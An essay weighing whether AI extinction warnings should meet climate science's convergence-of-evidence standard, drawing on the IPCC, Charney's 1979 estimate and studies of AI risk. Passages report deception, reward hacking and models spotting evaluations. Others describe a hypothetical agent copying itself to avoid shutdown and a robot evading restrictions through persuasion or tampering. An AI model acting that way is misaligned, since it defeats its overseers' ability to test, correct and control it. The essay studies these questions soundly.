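# Is a climate-science standard of evidence fair to forecasts about technologies not yet built?

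## The demand for climate-style evidence and the terms of the dispute

Some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Many critics argue that scientists came to accept that human activity warms the planet because many separate kinds of evidence supported that conclusion, and that nothing similar supports the warnings about AI. People who take the warnings seriously reply that nobody can gather such evidence about a machine that has not been built.

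In the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 15 May 2023, the George Mason University economist told host Russ Roberts that he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end. With COVID or climate change, he said, anyone can look at many models, decide whether to like them, and then see them "tested against data". On extinction from AI, he had found that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done", according to the excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post about the episode. Cowen asked supporters of the idea to show their models and assumptions so that other people could argue about them, but he did not call the idea false. Several readers began building a model in response.

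Six months later the demand had changed. In *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate*, a Bloomberg column of 18 November, Cowen (2023) considers whether AI will kill us all. He writes that the pessimists lack "an extensive body of peer-reviewed research" of the sort that supports climate-change arguments, and that in another context people might call this pseudo-science. The full text, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, does not complain about missing models. Cowen also points out that financial markets show no sign that investors expect doom.

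Cowen returned to the subject in a year-end episode of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2025). He argued that peer review had worked for climate change because it sorted strong claims from weak ones. The arguments for warming "really do hold up with a lot of different sources of support", he said, while the claim that the costs of warming are going up had proved much weaker. He put the burden of proof on those who were worried. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that by September 2026 Cowen was challenging them to make predictions that an investor could use.

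These are four different tests, and a claim could pass one and fail the rest. A model can be exact without any data behind it, a journal can publish a careful argument that contains no measurements, and market prices reflect what traders think. Only the remark about "different sources of support" refers to agreement among independent lines of evidence, which is the core of the climate standard and the property for which climate science is best known. The other tests are still useful. For example, peer review that removed bad arguments about AI would help everybody, including the people who are worried about it.

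### The catastrophe claim in four parts

The disputed claim goes roughly like this. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than people at most of the things that give people power over the world. Those systems will pursue aims that differ from what people want. People will fail to correct the difference in time, perhaps because they do not notice it or because the systems resist. The systems will then achieve their aims at humanity's expense, causing extinction or something about as bad.

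*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, attributes nearly this chain to 12 speakers. They argue that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, that most possible goals have no place for humans, and that a capable enough system pushes humans aside even if it hates no one. Four speakers relied only on the claim that correction fails. They argued that control is hopeless because a much more intelligent agent can predict and exploit a less intelligent one.

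All four parts have to hold, so their chances multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that very capable systems have a 90 per cent chance of arriving. If they arrive, the chance that their aims differ in a dangerous way is 50 per cent; if so, the chance that people fail to correct them is 40 per cent; and if people fail, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. Even complete proof that capable systems are coming would raise this only to 10 per cent. Evidence that halved the chance of dangerous aims, from 50 to 25 per cent, would cut it to 4.5 per cent.

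Capability also has the best evidence, because that evidence concerns a trend in systems that already exist. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, noted that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the end of the year, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cowen does not dispute this part. According to a Cato Institute podcast, he is one of hundreds of people who signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

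The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, so it makes little sense to extrapolate a single quantity called intelligence up to superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last across very different tasks, and that nobody has a compelling argument for where the improvement will stop. His reply allows for a plateau but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know that it is near.

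The agreement about capability matters for Cowen's market test. Yglesias splits the worriers' thesis into two steps, transformative progress and then a nontrivial chance of extinction, and observes that the investment advice depends mainly on the first. The worriers he knows have mostly told him to buy. A calm or rising stock market is therefore weak evidence about the chance of extinction, whether or not it is good evidence about progress.

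The evidence about aims also comes partly from existing systems, though much depends on what "differ" means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions of misalignment, the technical term for this mismatch. Some concern a system's goals and others its behaviour. On a broad definition, it would be unsurprising if artificial agents were misaligned to some degree, but a catastrophe requires a good deal more than that. The sceptics discussed in the paper doubt that ordinary misalignment leads to the pursuit of goals on a catastrophic scale.

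In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence from 19 studies, covering systems available up to mid-2025, for eight properties that a system would need to escape human control. They rated six properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers intended. They rated situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", and the two studies of self-replication had opposing results. The most common weakness was that results from artificial set-ups may not carry over to ordinary use.

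Whether people would fail to correct a dangerous system depends on both machines and institutions, only some of which exist. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. This finding concerns current models and does not settle how well future safeguards would work against a far more capable system.

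The catastrophe itself has no precedent, so people rely on scenarios. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens its attack on AI doom with one of these, the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. A reader can ask whether each step follows from the one before, but has no earlier extinction to compare it with. People nevertheless estimate the probability of catastrophe, using judgement because there are no past cases to count. Pinker cites Alexander's estimates of between one in five and one in three. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) objects to the uncritical reception of a figure above 10 per cent within a decade, which came from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

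Critics of the climate standard object that no forecast about a future system could meet it. The standard calls for observed damage and models checked against outcomes, which are available only once the system exists, so it would rule out true warnings as readily as false ones.

Defenders of the standard reply that it shows how uncertain the claim is. If nobody can yet get good evidence about a future system, then nobody, including the people issuing the warning, knows much about it yet.

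### Five terms and a damp ceiling

Both sides use a few terms from the sciences, which one household example can explain. A householder finds a damp patch on a bedroom ceiling and suspects a leaking pipe under the bathroom above.

*Convergence* means that separate kinds of evidence agree and would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a damp patch on a ceiling grows during a dry week, the water meter turns while every tap is shut, and a moisture probe gives its highest reading directly below the bath. Each sign could mislead by itself, but without a leak, it would take three unrelated accidents to produce all of them.

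A *mechanism* is an account of how the cause produces the effect. Here a joint has cracked, and water drips onto a beam, runs along it and soaks the plaster at the lowest point. Having a mechanism is different from having evidence, since a plumber can describe how an intact pipe might one day leak.

*Attribution* means working out how much of an effect each cause produced. A damp patch on a ceiling could come from shower steam, a slipped roof tile or a leaking bath pipe. If the householder closes the valve to the bath and the patch stops growing, while the showers and the rain go on as before, then the pipe caused most of the damage.

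A *projection* is a forecast that depends on a stated condition. For example, if a leak continues at its current rate and nobody closes the valve, the ceiling plaster will fall within a month. If somebody does close the valve, an intact ceiling at the end of the month does not refute the projection.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is false. Suppose the householder initially gives a leak one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4. If there is a leak, the meter will turn with the taps shut 90 per cent of the time. If there is none, it will still turn 10 per cent of the time, because a toilet cistern may be refilling. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If the meter turns, multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, a probability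 of 9/13, or about 69 per cent.

The damp patch on the ceiling, which grows in dry weather, is a second sign. If this happens 60 per cent of the time with a leak and 20 per cent without, the ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 27 to 4 and the probability to 27/31, about 87 per cent. The householder may multiply again only because the two signs can mislead for different reasons; a refilling cistern cannot make the ceiling damp. A high water bill would add almost nothing, since it comes from the same meter.

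Evidence that is equally likely with or without a leak has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however striking it looks. Likewise, a laboratory demonstration of AI deception supports the catastrophe claim only to the extent that such a demonstration would be less likely if the claim were false.

### Belief, confidence and action

*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), a blog post, reproduces the EconTalk episode's description, which lists two complaints against the worriers, one about evidence and one about policy. They need to make a more convincing case, and they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. The November column connects the two complaints in consecutive sentences, arguing that the research is missing and so the worriers are asking everyone to stop a major technology on very little evidence.

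That step runs together three questions: what to believe, how confident to be in that belief, and what to do about it.

Two people can agree on how likely something is but have different levels of confidence in that estimate, because one has much more evidence. A plumber and a tenant may both say there is a 20 per cent chance that a damp ceiling in their building means a leak. The plumber has opened up 50 such ceilings and found 10 leaks, whereas the tenant is guessing. If the next ceiling does hide a leak, the plumber's estimate rises to 11 in 51, or about 22 per cent, while the tenant might reasonably double theirs or more.

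Readers often confuse statements about how strong the evidence for AI risk is with statements about how probable the risk is. Uuk and colleagues state that "weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. In a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar found it "hard to be extremely confident" that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large existential risk, and equally hard to be extremely confident that they pose none. Someone who accepts her conclusion could put the risk at 2 per cent or at 30 per cent.

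Low confidence in a forecast also doesn't settle what to do. Alexander made this objection to Cowen in 2023, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen had argued that every specific future with AI, including extinction, is a distant possibility, and had concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander, who then put the existential risk at 33 per cent, answered that being unsure what will happen is no reason to expect safety. It is no reason to expect disaster either. Cowen also gave a separate reason for going ahead, that AI will probably lower the total risk to humanity by improving the science that protects us from other dangers. That claim needs evidence as much as the pessimists' claim does.

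What to do depends on costs as well as chances. Suppose an inspection costs £80 and would catch any leak in time to prevent a ceiling collapse, which would cost £2,000 to repair. At a 20 per cent chance of a leak, the expected loss is 0.2 × £2,000 = £400, so the inspection is worth paying for. The same is true at any chance above 4 per cent, since 80 ÷ 2,000 = 0.04. Replacing the whole bathroom for £6,000 to save the ceiling would not be worth it even if the leak were certain. Better evidence about the pipe would therefore change neither decision unless it lowered the chance of a leak below 4 per cent.

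Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Given their weak ratings, Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in better tests rather than dismissal or short-term alarm. Cowen's position is closer to this than his talk of pseudo-science suggests. He wants a confirmed body of research before anyone stops a major technology, but he does not require it before supporting the people who are trying to make AI safer. He writes that "we should continue to encourage" their work.

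## Stating what the climate standard requires, and when climate science met it

Cowen's phrase "different sources of support" describes today's climate science, after more than sixty years of carbon dioxide measurements and several decades of obvious warming. Climate scientists issued warnings long before they had most of that evidence, so a fair comparison with AI has to specify a date in the history of climate science. It also has to specify a claim, because climate scientists are much surer that people have warmed the planet than that an ice sheet will collapse.

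### The evidence that people have warmed the planet

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose authors review the published research every five to eight years. Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, summarise its latest review of the physical science. The main lines of evidence are these:

- Laboratory measurements show how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, which lets physicists calculate how much extra heat a given increase will trap.
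- The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 410 in 2019, and human activities caused the rise.
- Thermometers show that the decade 2011–2020 was about 1.09°C warmer than the second half of the nineteenth century.
- The ocean has absorbed 91 per cent of the added heat, so the air cannot have warmed simply by drawing heat out of the sea.
- Almost all the world's glaciers have retreated together since the 1950s, and sea level has risen by about 20 centimetres since 1901.
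- Natural archives of past climate show that the surface has warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period for at least 2,000 years.
- Climate models reproduce the observed warming when they include human influences, and fail to when they include only the sun and volcanoes.

Most of these lines of evidence could mislead for different reasons. For example, a city growing around a thermometer will raise its readings but will not melt a glacier. Thermometers and glaciers show that the planet has warmed, while the physics and the model comparisons show why.

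Allan and colleagues attribute about 1.07°C of warming to people, almost exactly the 1.06°C that thermometers recorded over the same period. Greenhouse gases probably added between 1.0 and 2.0°C, and other human influences, mainly reflective air pollution, took away up to 0.8°C. The sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by at most 0.1°C either way, and the climate's own fluctuations by at most 0.2°C. Even if both were at the top of their likely ranges, they would explain only 0.3°C, or 28 per cent of the warming. Scientists reached these results both by using models to separate the causes of observed temperatures and by multiplying the change in heating by the climate's estimated response.

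### How the IPCC grades a finding

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets the grading rules, which the 2021 review still followed. A team of authors first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rates the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of evidence are consistent. Critics of the AI warnings ask for this convergence.

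The team uses these two ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. No formula turns the ratings into a confidence level. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report only the two ratings, without a confidence level.

For the chance that something has happened or will happen, which is a separate matter from confidence, the IPCC uses a set of words with fixed percentages:

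| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a "likely" outcome may have a probability of 70 per cent or 99 per cent. A team can also have high confidence that an event is unlikely. Unless the team says otherwise, a likelihood word implies that its confidence is high or very high. Where the evidence is overwhelming, the team may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers.

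Several of the rules bear on the argument about AI. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so a forecaster who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent because they had no idea would break that rule. When one finding depends on another, authors should grade the two separately. Each of the four parts of the AI catastrophe claim would then get its own grade, and strong evidence about capability could not raise the grade of a weak argument about extinction. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion.

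The IPCC's scheme sets no minimum level of confidence for including a finding. Authors may report findings of low or very low confidence on matters of major concern if they explain why, and the guidance encourages them to describe improbable outcomes with severe consequences. A poorly supported claim about a catastrophe could therefore appear in an IPCC report with a low confidence rating. Cowen complains that the AI pessimists lack a body of research, but under these rules that is a reason to give their claims a low rating, not to exclude them.

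### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC took 31 years to reach its present wording on human influence. Its first report, in 1990, found that the warming of the previous century was broadly consistent with climate models but also about as large as natural variability. The IPCC expected unequivocal detection of a stronger greenhouse effect to take another decade or more.

A post on the forum nyx.cz lists the wordings that followed. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". By 2013 it called human influence "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the middle of the twentieth century.

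The 2021 report calls it "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Ed Hawkins, an IPCC author, describes this as "a statement of fact" in Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, which compares the 2013 and 2021 summaries. The sentence is more certain than its predecessor but claims less, since it does not state how much of the warming people caused. Allan and colleagues give the amount separately, as a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C.

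When climate science met the standard depends on how high a critic sets it. In 1990 even the IPCC did not think observations had settled whether greenhouse gases were causing the recent warming. A critic who wanted a probability above 90 per cent that they had caused most of it would have had to wait until 2007, and one who wanted a statement of fact would have had to wait until 2021.

### What scientists could say in 1979

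The best-known early estimate of future warming came well before any of this, in July 1979, when nine scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, under the meteorologist Jule Charney. The White House science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the subject. According to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019), the world had, if anything, cooled since mid-century, and some journalists were speculating about an ice age. Like the chemists who had recently warned about the ozone layer, the group was forecasting harm that nobody had yet observed.

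In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues asked how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Scientists call this amount of warming climate sensitivity. The researchers avoided predicting how much fuel people would burn.

Part of the calculation can be done by hand. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating to each square metre of the planet, and the surface warms until the planet sheds 4 extra watts to space. A warmer planet radiates more heat, about 4 extra watts per degree if nothing else changes, so it would warm by 4 ÷ 4 = 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and cuts the extra loss to about 2 watts per degree, giving 4 ÷ 2 = 2°C. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. This lowers the loss by roughly another 0.3 watts per degree, to 1.7, and 4 ÷ 1.7 is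 about 2.4°C. The group thought that 1.7 could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction, so the warming could be anywhere from 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6°C to 4 ÷ 0.9, which they gave as 4.5°C.

Charney and colleagues relied more heavily on five runs of three-dimensional climate models from two American laboratories. Only one of the five had appeared in print. One was in a draft paper, another was in a research proposal, and the group learned of the other two through personal communication. The runs gave average warming of between about 2 and 3.9°C. The group thought that one laboratory's models tended to understate some of the amplifying effects and the other's to overstate them, so they took 2°C and 3.5°C as rough bounds. Mostly because of doubts about clouds, they then lowered the bottom by half a degree and raised the top by a full degree, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near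 3°C. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

This fell some way short of what Cowen asks of the AI pessimists. The model runs had no extensive peer-reviewed literature behind them, and both sets of models ignored the heat that ocean currents carry and handled clouds crudely. But no run produced negligible warming, and the group had searched for an overlooked process that could cancel the effect and found none.

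They also explained why waiting for confirmation could be risky. The deeper ocean might absorb enough heat to delay visible warming by decades, and by the time it appeared, a considerable change in climate would be unavoidable. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, wrote that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

Later work has largely supported the estimate. In 2020, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues published *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, which combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks such as clouds and water vapour, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Charney's group had relied almost entirely on the first. Sherwood and colleagues found that a sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three, and that the cooling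 of the last ice age was strong evidence against anything above 4.5°C.

| Assessment | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | Probability attached to the range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | at least 66% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | at least 66% |

The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2021 was 3°C, the same as Charney's in 1979, and its likely range was half as wide. In 2013 the IPCC was still giving the 1979 range, although it already considered human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause of recent warming. Scientists had therefore become nearly certain about the cause of past warming before they narrowed the range for a number central to predicting future warming.

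Sherwood and colleagues obtained their narrower range because they judged the three lines of evidence to be largely independent. They acknowledge that climate models help to interpret all three, so an error in the models could affect every line at once. When they varied their assumptions to allow for such problems, the 66 per cent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

### How the old projections turned out

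A good estimate of sensitivity could still have been luck. In 2020, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, tested the early models more broadly by comparing 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2001 with later observations. A projection passed if its difference from observations could plausibly be zero, given the uncertainties. Ten passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

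That comparison mixes errors about how the climate responds to extra heating with errors about how much pollution people will emit. To separate them, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of added heating.

Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from an extra 1.0 watt of heating per square metre (the figures here are invented). Emissions then grow more slowly than the modeller assumed, so the heating rises by only 0.7 watts and the world warms by 0.42°C. The projection was 43 per cent too high, but the model had the climate's response to heating exactly right, because the projected and actual warming per watt were both 0.6°C (0.6 ÷ 1.0 and 0.42 ÷ 0.7).

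On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The correction added five projections that had missed on temperature alone, but it also removed one that had passed.

The best known of the five is the middle scenario that NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, partly because it assumed that heating would grow 27 per cent faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response to heating was about 21 per cent too strong, which is within the uncertainty.

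Some of the successes from the 1970s were partly luck. Several of those models left out the delay in warming that the ocean causes, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their heating too weak, and the two errors partly cancelled. Even so, these modellers correctly projected substantial warming when most people thought the world had been cooling.

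Nobody could have run this test in 1979, because projected warming has to grow large enough to stand out from natural variation before it can be checked. Hausfather and colleagues used about 30 years of data to test the earliest models. The first users of climate models therefore did not have the track record that makes the models credible today.

### Ice sheets and ocean currents

The evidence discussed so far supports the claims that people caused past warming and that further emissions will cause more. A third claim, that warming will set off an abrupt and irreversible disaster, is closest in subject to the AI warnings but has much weaker support.

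Projections of ordinary warming include probabilities, but these depend on the path that emissions take. Allan and colleagues report that by the end of this century the world will very likely be 2.1 to 3.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century if emissions follow an intermediate path, and 3.3 to 5.7°C warmer if they are very high. They do not assess how likely each path is, which would require forecasting what governments and consumers will do, so they give no overall probability of, say, 4°C of warming.

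The grades are much lower for the Antarctic ice sheet. There is only limited evidence, with medium agreement, that people have contributed to its recent losses, and only limited evidence for the instabilities that could greatly speed up those losses for centuries. With very high emissions, sea level is likely to rise by between 0.63 and 1.01 metres by 2100. Allan and colleagues cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, but they give that figure low confidence because of "deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes".

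The IPCC calls such possibilities "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", even though the category also includes outcomes whose probability is not well known. In one IPCC illustration, the term refers to a climate sensitivity outside the range of 2 to 5°C, which has at most a 10 per cent chance. No comparable figure exists for the collapse of the Antarctic ice.

Research since 2021 gives reasonable cause for concern about tipping points, thresholds beyond which change becomes abrupt or hard to reverse, but there is still nothing like the agreement that supports "unequivocal". The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* reports that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have passed a tipping point. It also reports early indications of trouble in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, but medium confidence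 that the circulation's decline will not become an abrupt collapse this century. *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points* (2021), on the website climatetippingpoints.info, describes the danger from tipping points as "a small but real risk" if emissions continue.

Climate scientists have one advantage here, because the Earth has been warm before. Around 125,000 years ago the planet was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and the sea probably stood 5 to 10 metres higher than now. That shows how much ice a slightly warmer world can eventually lose, but not how fast.

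### Which climate claim to compare with which AI claim

The claim that AI systems will become far more capable is most like the carbon dioxide projections of 1979. Scientists had measured a rise from 314 to 334 parts per million over 21 years, and they extended the trend. Charney and colleagues expected the concentration to double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4 per cent a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2 per cent, and not until well into the twenty-second century if it stopped growing. The concentration in 2019 was only about 41 per cent above their mid-nineteenth-century estimate of 290 parts per million, so the early date was wrong although the measurements were sound. AI researchers have also measured a steep rise, and whether it continues likewise depends on how much people invest.

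For claims about dangerous aims in AI, the right climate comparison depends on whether the claim concerns present or future systems. Current models sometimes deceive people or exploit loopholes, and researchers can ask what causes this, much as climate scientists ask what caused past warming. The evidence is more like the climate evidence of 1990 than that of 2021, because the observations are consistent with dangerous aims but could also be products of artificial test conditions. The claim that far more capable systems will have dangerous aims is a projection, comparable to the Charney estimate. It most resembles the part of that estimate concerning clouds, where the group could describe processes that would increase or reduce warming but had no reliable way to calculate their net effect.

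Whether people will fail to correct a dangerous AI system depends partly on human choices, as future emissions do. Climate scientists deal with such choices by making their forecasts conditional on them. AI researchers could do the same, for instance by estimating what would happen if companies released a certain kind of system without a certain safeguard. Critics could not then fairly demand a single probability of catastrophe, since the IPCC does not give one for climate. But pessimists who quote such a probability also go beyond what climate scientists do, so they cannot cite the authority of climate science to support it.

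An AI catastrophe is best compared with the collapse of an ice sheet or an ocean current, as scientists now understand those dangers. Climate science cannot offer "unequivocal" evidence about its own worst outcomes, so requiring such evidence of extinction from AI sets a higher standard. The AI claim is still weaker than the climate one, because there is no record of an earlier AI catastrophe to study, as there is for past changes in ice sheets and ocean currents.

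Critics of the AI warnings have a strong objection to any comparison with climate science in 1979. Charney's group lacked a visible warming signal, but it had 21 years of direct carbon dioxide measurements and a well-tested theory of how the gas traps heat. Laboratory experiments had directly checked the methods behind the estimate of 4 watts of heating, satellite data supported them indirectly, and the group trusted the result to within 25 per cent. Scientists could also catch one another's mistakes. When an interim report that year put the heating at 6 to 8 watts, Charney's group showed that this was 1.5 to 2 times too high.

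The objection does not justify returning to the 2021 standard, since the Charney group's warning was reasonable without most of the evidence that came later. But it does limit how much the pessimists gain from choosing an earlier date. They can point to measured growth in capability, as Charney could point to measured growth in carbon dioxide, but they have no counterpart to the 4 watts, a tested quantity that connects the growth to the harm. So two researchers who disagree about how far a capable system's aims will stray from its designers' intentions have no calculation to check, and neither can show that the other is wrong by a factor of two.

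## Testing whether a technology not yet built could meet the standard

The AI pessimists have no tested quantity like Charney's 4 watts, and many of them reply that nobody could have one for a machine that does not exist. Written out in full, the reply goes like this:

1. The climate standard requires observed harm, a demonstrated cause of that harm, and models that people have checked against outcomes.
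2. Nobody can obtain any of these before the technology exists.
3. The AI warnings concern systems that nobody has built.
4. The warnings therefore fail the standard today, whether they are true or false.
5. If true and false claims are equally certain to fail a test, failing it is no evidence against a claim.
6. The AI warnings' failure is therefore no evidence against them.

Lines 4 and 6 follow from the others, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the four premises.

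Few people dispute that the systems are unbuilt. The standard as described fits the climate evidence of 2021, but Charney's group gave a reasonable warning in 1979 without any observed harm. Independent lines of evidence need not include damage, so a critic can drop the demand for observed harm and still ask that those lines agree. The premise about tests that every claim fails is sound as worded, but it helps the pessimists only if true and false warnings are equally likely to fail. The premise that none of the evidence can exist before the systems are built is too strong.

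### What can exist before the technology does

At least four kinds of evidence can come first:

- A theory can predict what an unbuilt system will do, as physics predicted warming before thermometers clearly showed it.
- Small-scale experiments can test part of the theory. For example, researchers can give a present-day AI system a badly specified goal and see whether it exploits the mistake.
- Trends in existing systems, such as the length of the tasks they can finish, give some idea of what later systems will be able to do.
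- Precursor failures are smaller versions of the predicted disaster. If an AI agent copied itself to another computer to avoid shutdown, and its operators then found and deleted the copy, that would be one.

Each of these can be evidence about the wrong thing. A Finnish critic of the AI warnings calls this "evidence mismatch" in a forum post, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*. One example is the measured growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Computers can check code automatically, which makes it easier to train AI to program, so the critic thinks the trend is no evidence of progress elsewhere. That goes too far, but the trend is weaker evidence about political persuasion, for example, than about programming.

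The same critic wants results that survive wide scrutiny and replication, but does not insist on peer review before publication. Experiments and trends can meet that standard before anyone builds a superhuman system, because other laboratories can repeat the experiments and check the trends. Pessimists therefore can't use the impossibility argument to excuse weak evidence about how capable AI is becoming or how present systems behave.

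It does excuse them from producing two other things, the first of which is a figure for how often the outcome occurs. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but nobody can count extinctions caused by AI. Even if AI were an old technology, the count would be misleading, because people can only look back on a history they survived.

An event also leaves traces, such as retreating glaciers or fossils, which are helpful but do not always show what caused it. Mastodons, large relatives of the elephant, had died out by 11,000 years ago, and according to *Anthropologists create computational model to predict likelihood of future animal extinctions* (2024), scientists still debate whether human hunting or climate change was responsible. Some sceptics conclude that if experts cannot explain an extinction that has happened, they have little hope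 of predicting one that has not. This is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios, including those in which everything turns out well.

### Whether a mathematical model could be informative

Cowen asked for a mathematical model, which seems like something people could produce before the technology exists. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what such a model would have to contain. It considers the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. The paper calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true, or on whether anyone could build an AI powerful enough to test it.

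Their example of a rocket illustrates the method. Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at the Moon's present position, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. An accurate model of the flight might need calculus, which neither of them understands and which their world may not have invented. But a much cruder model could still help them judge Bob's argument. It would have to include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion, and the rocket's travel time. A model with a stationary Moon would be useless however precise it was. Even a model with all three features could fail, for instance by leaving out the Moon's diameter.

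Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for a common argument that powerful AI would cause extinction. For each step, they identify something a model must include before anyone can use it to test whether the step is right.

| Step in the argument | What a model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they value | Human concerns such as "harm" must not be basic, ready-made items | An agent with two possible actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
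| A badly specified goal gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre full of objects that nobody can change |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcome must represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions on a powerful AI fail | There must be at least one realistic way round the restrictions | A copy of the Earth built inside the video game *Minecraft* |

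For the last step, they imagine a robot that wants power and whose makers have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that hasn't been given that order, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of. A model needs to allow for at least one of these. It might contain other agents that respond flexibly to the AI, let the AI copy itself, place the restrictions inside the world where the AI can tamper with them, or include facts the designer does not know.

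Any argument must meet two further conditions. First, somebody must have at least tried to make the model realistic. The rules of chess are a good model of a game of chess but a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms. Second, an outstanding team of experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy for each goal, or something close to it, and prove that they have done so. Experts can do this for some forms of poker, but not for the real world or a perfect simulation of it.

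Everything in the table makes the last condition harder to meet. Kovarik and colleagues describe about a dozen imaginary worlds to show that their conditions are distinct, and experts could not solve any of them in this sense. A model that includes every part of the argument may be too complicated to solve, and simplifying it enough to solve will tend to leave something out. The alternative is to experiment, but informative experiments might require more and more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if there is one. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods.

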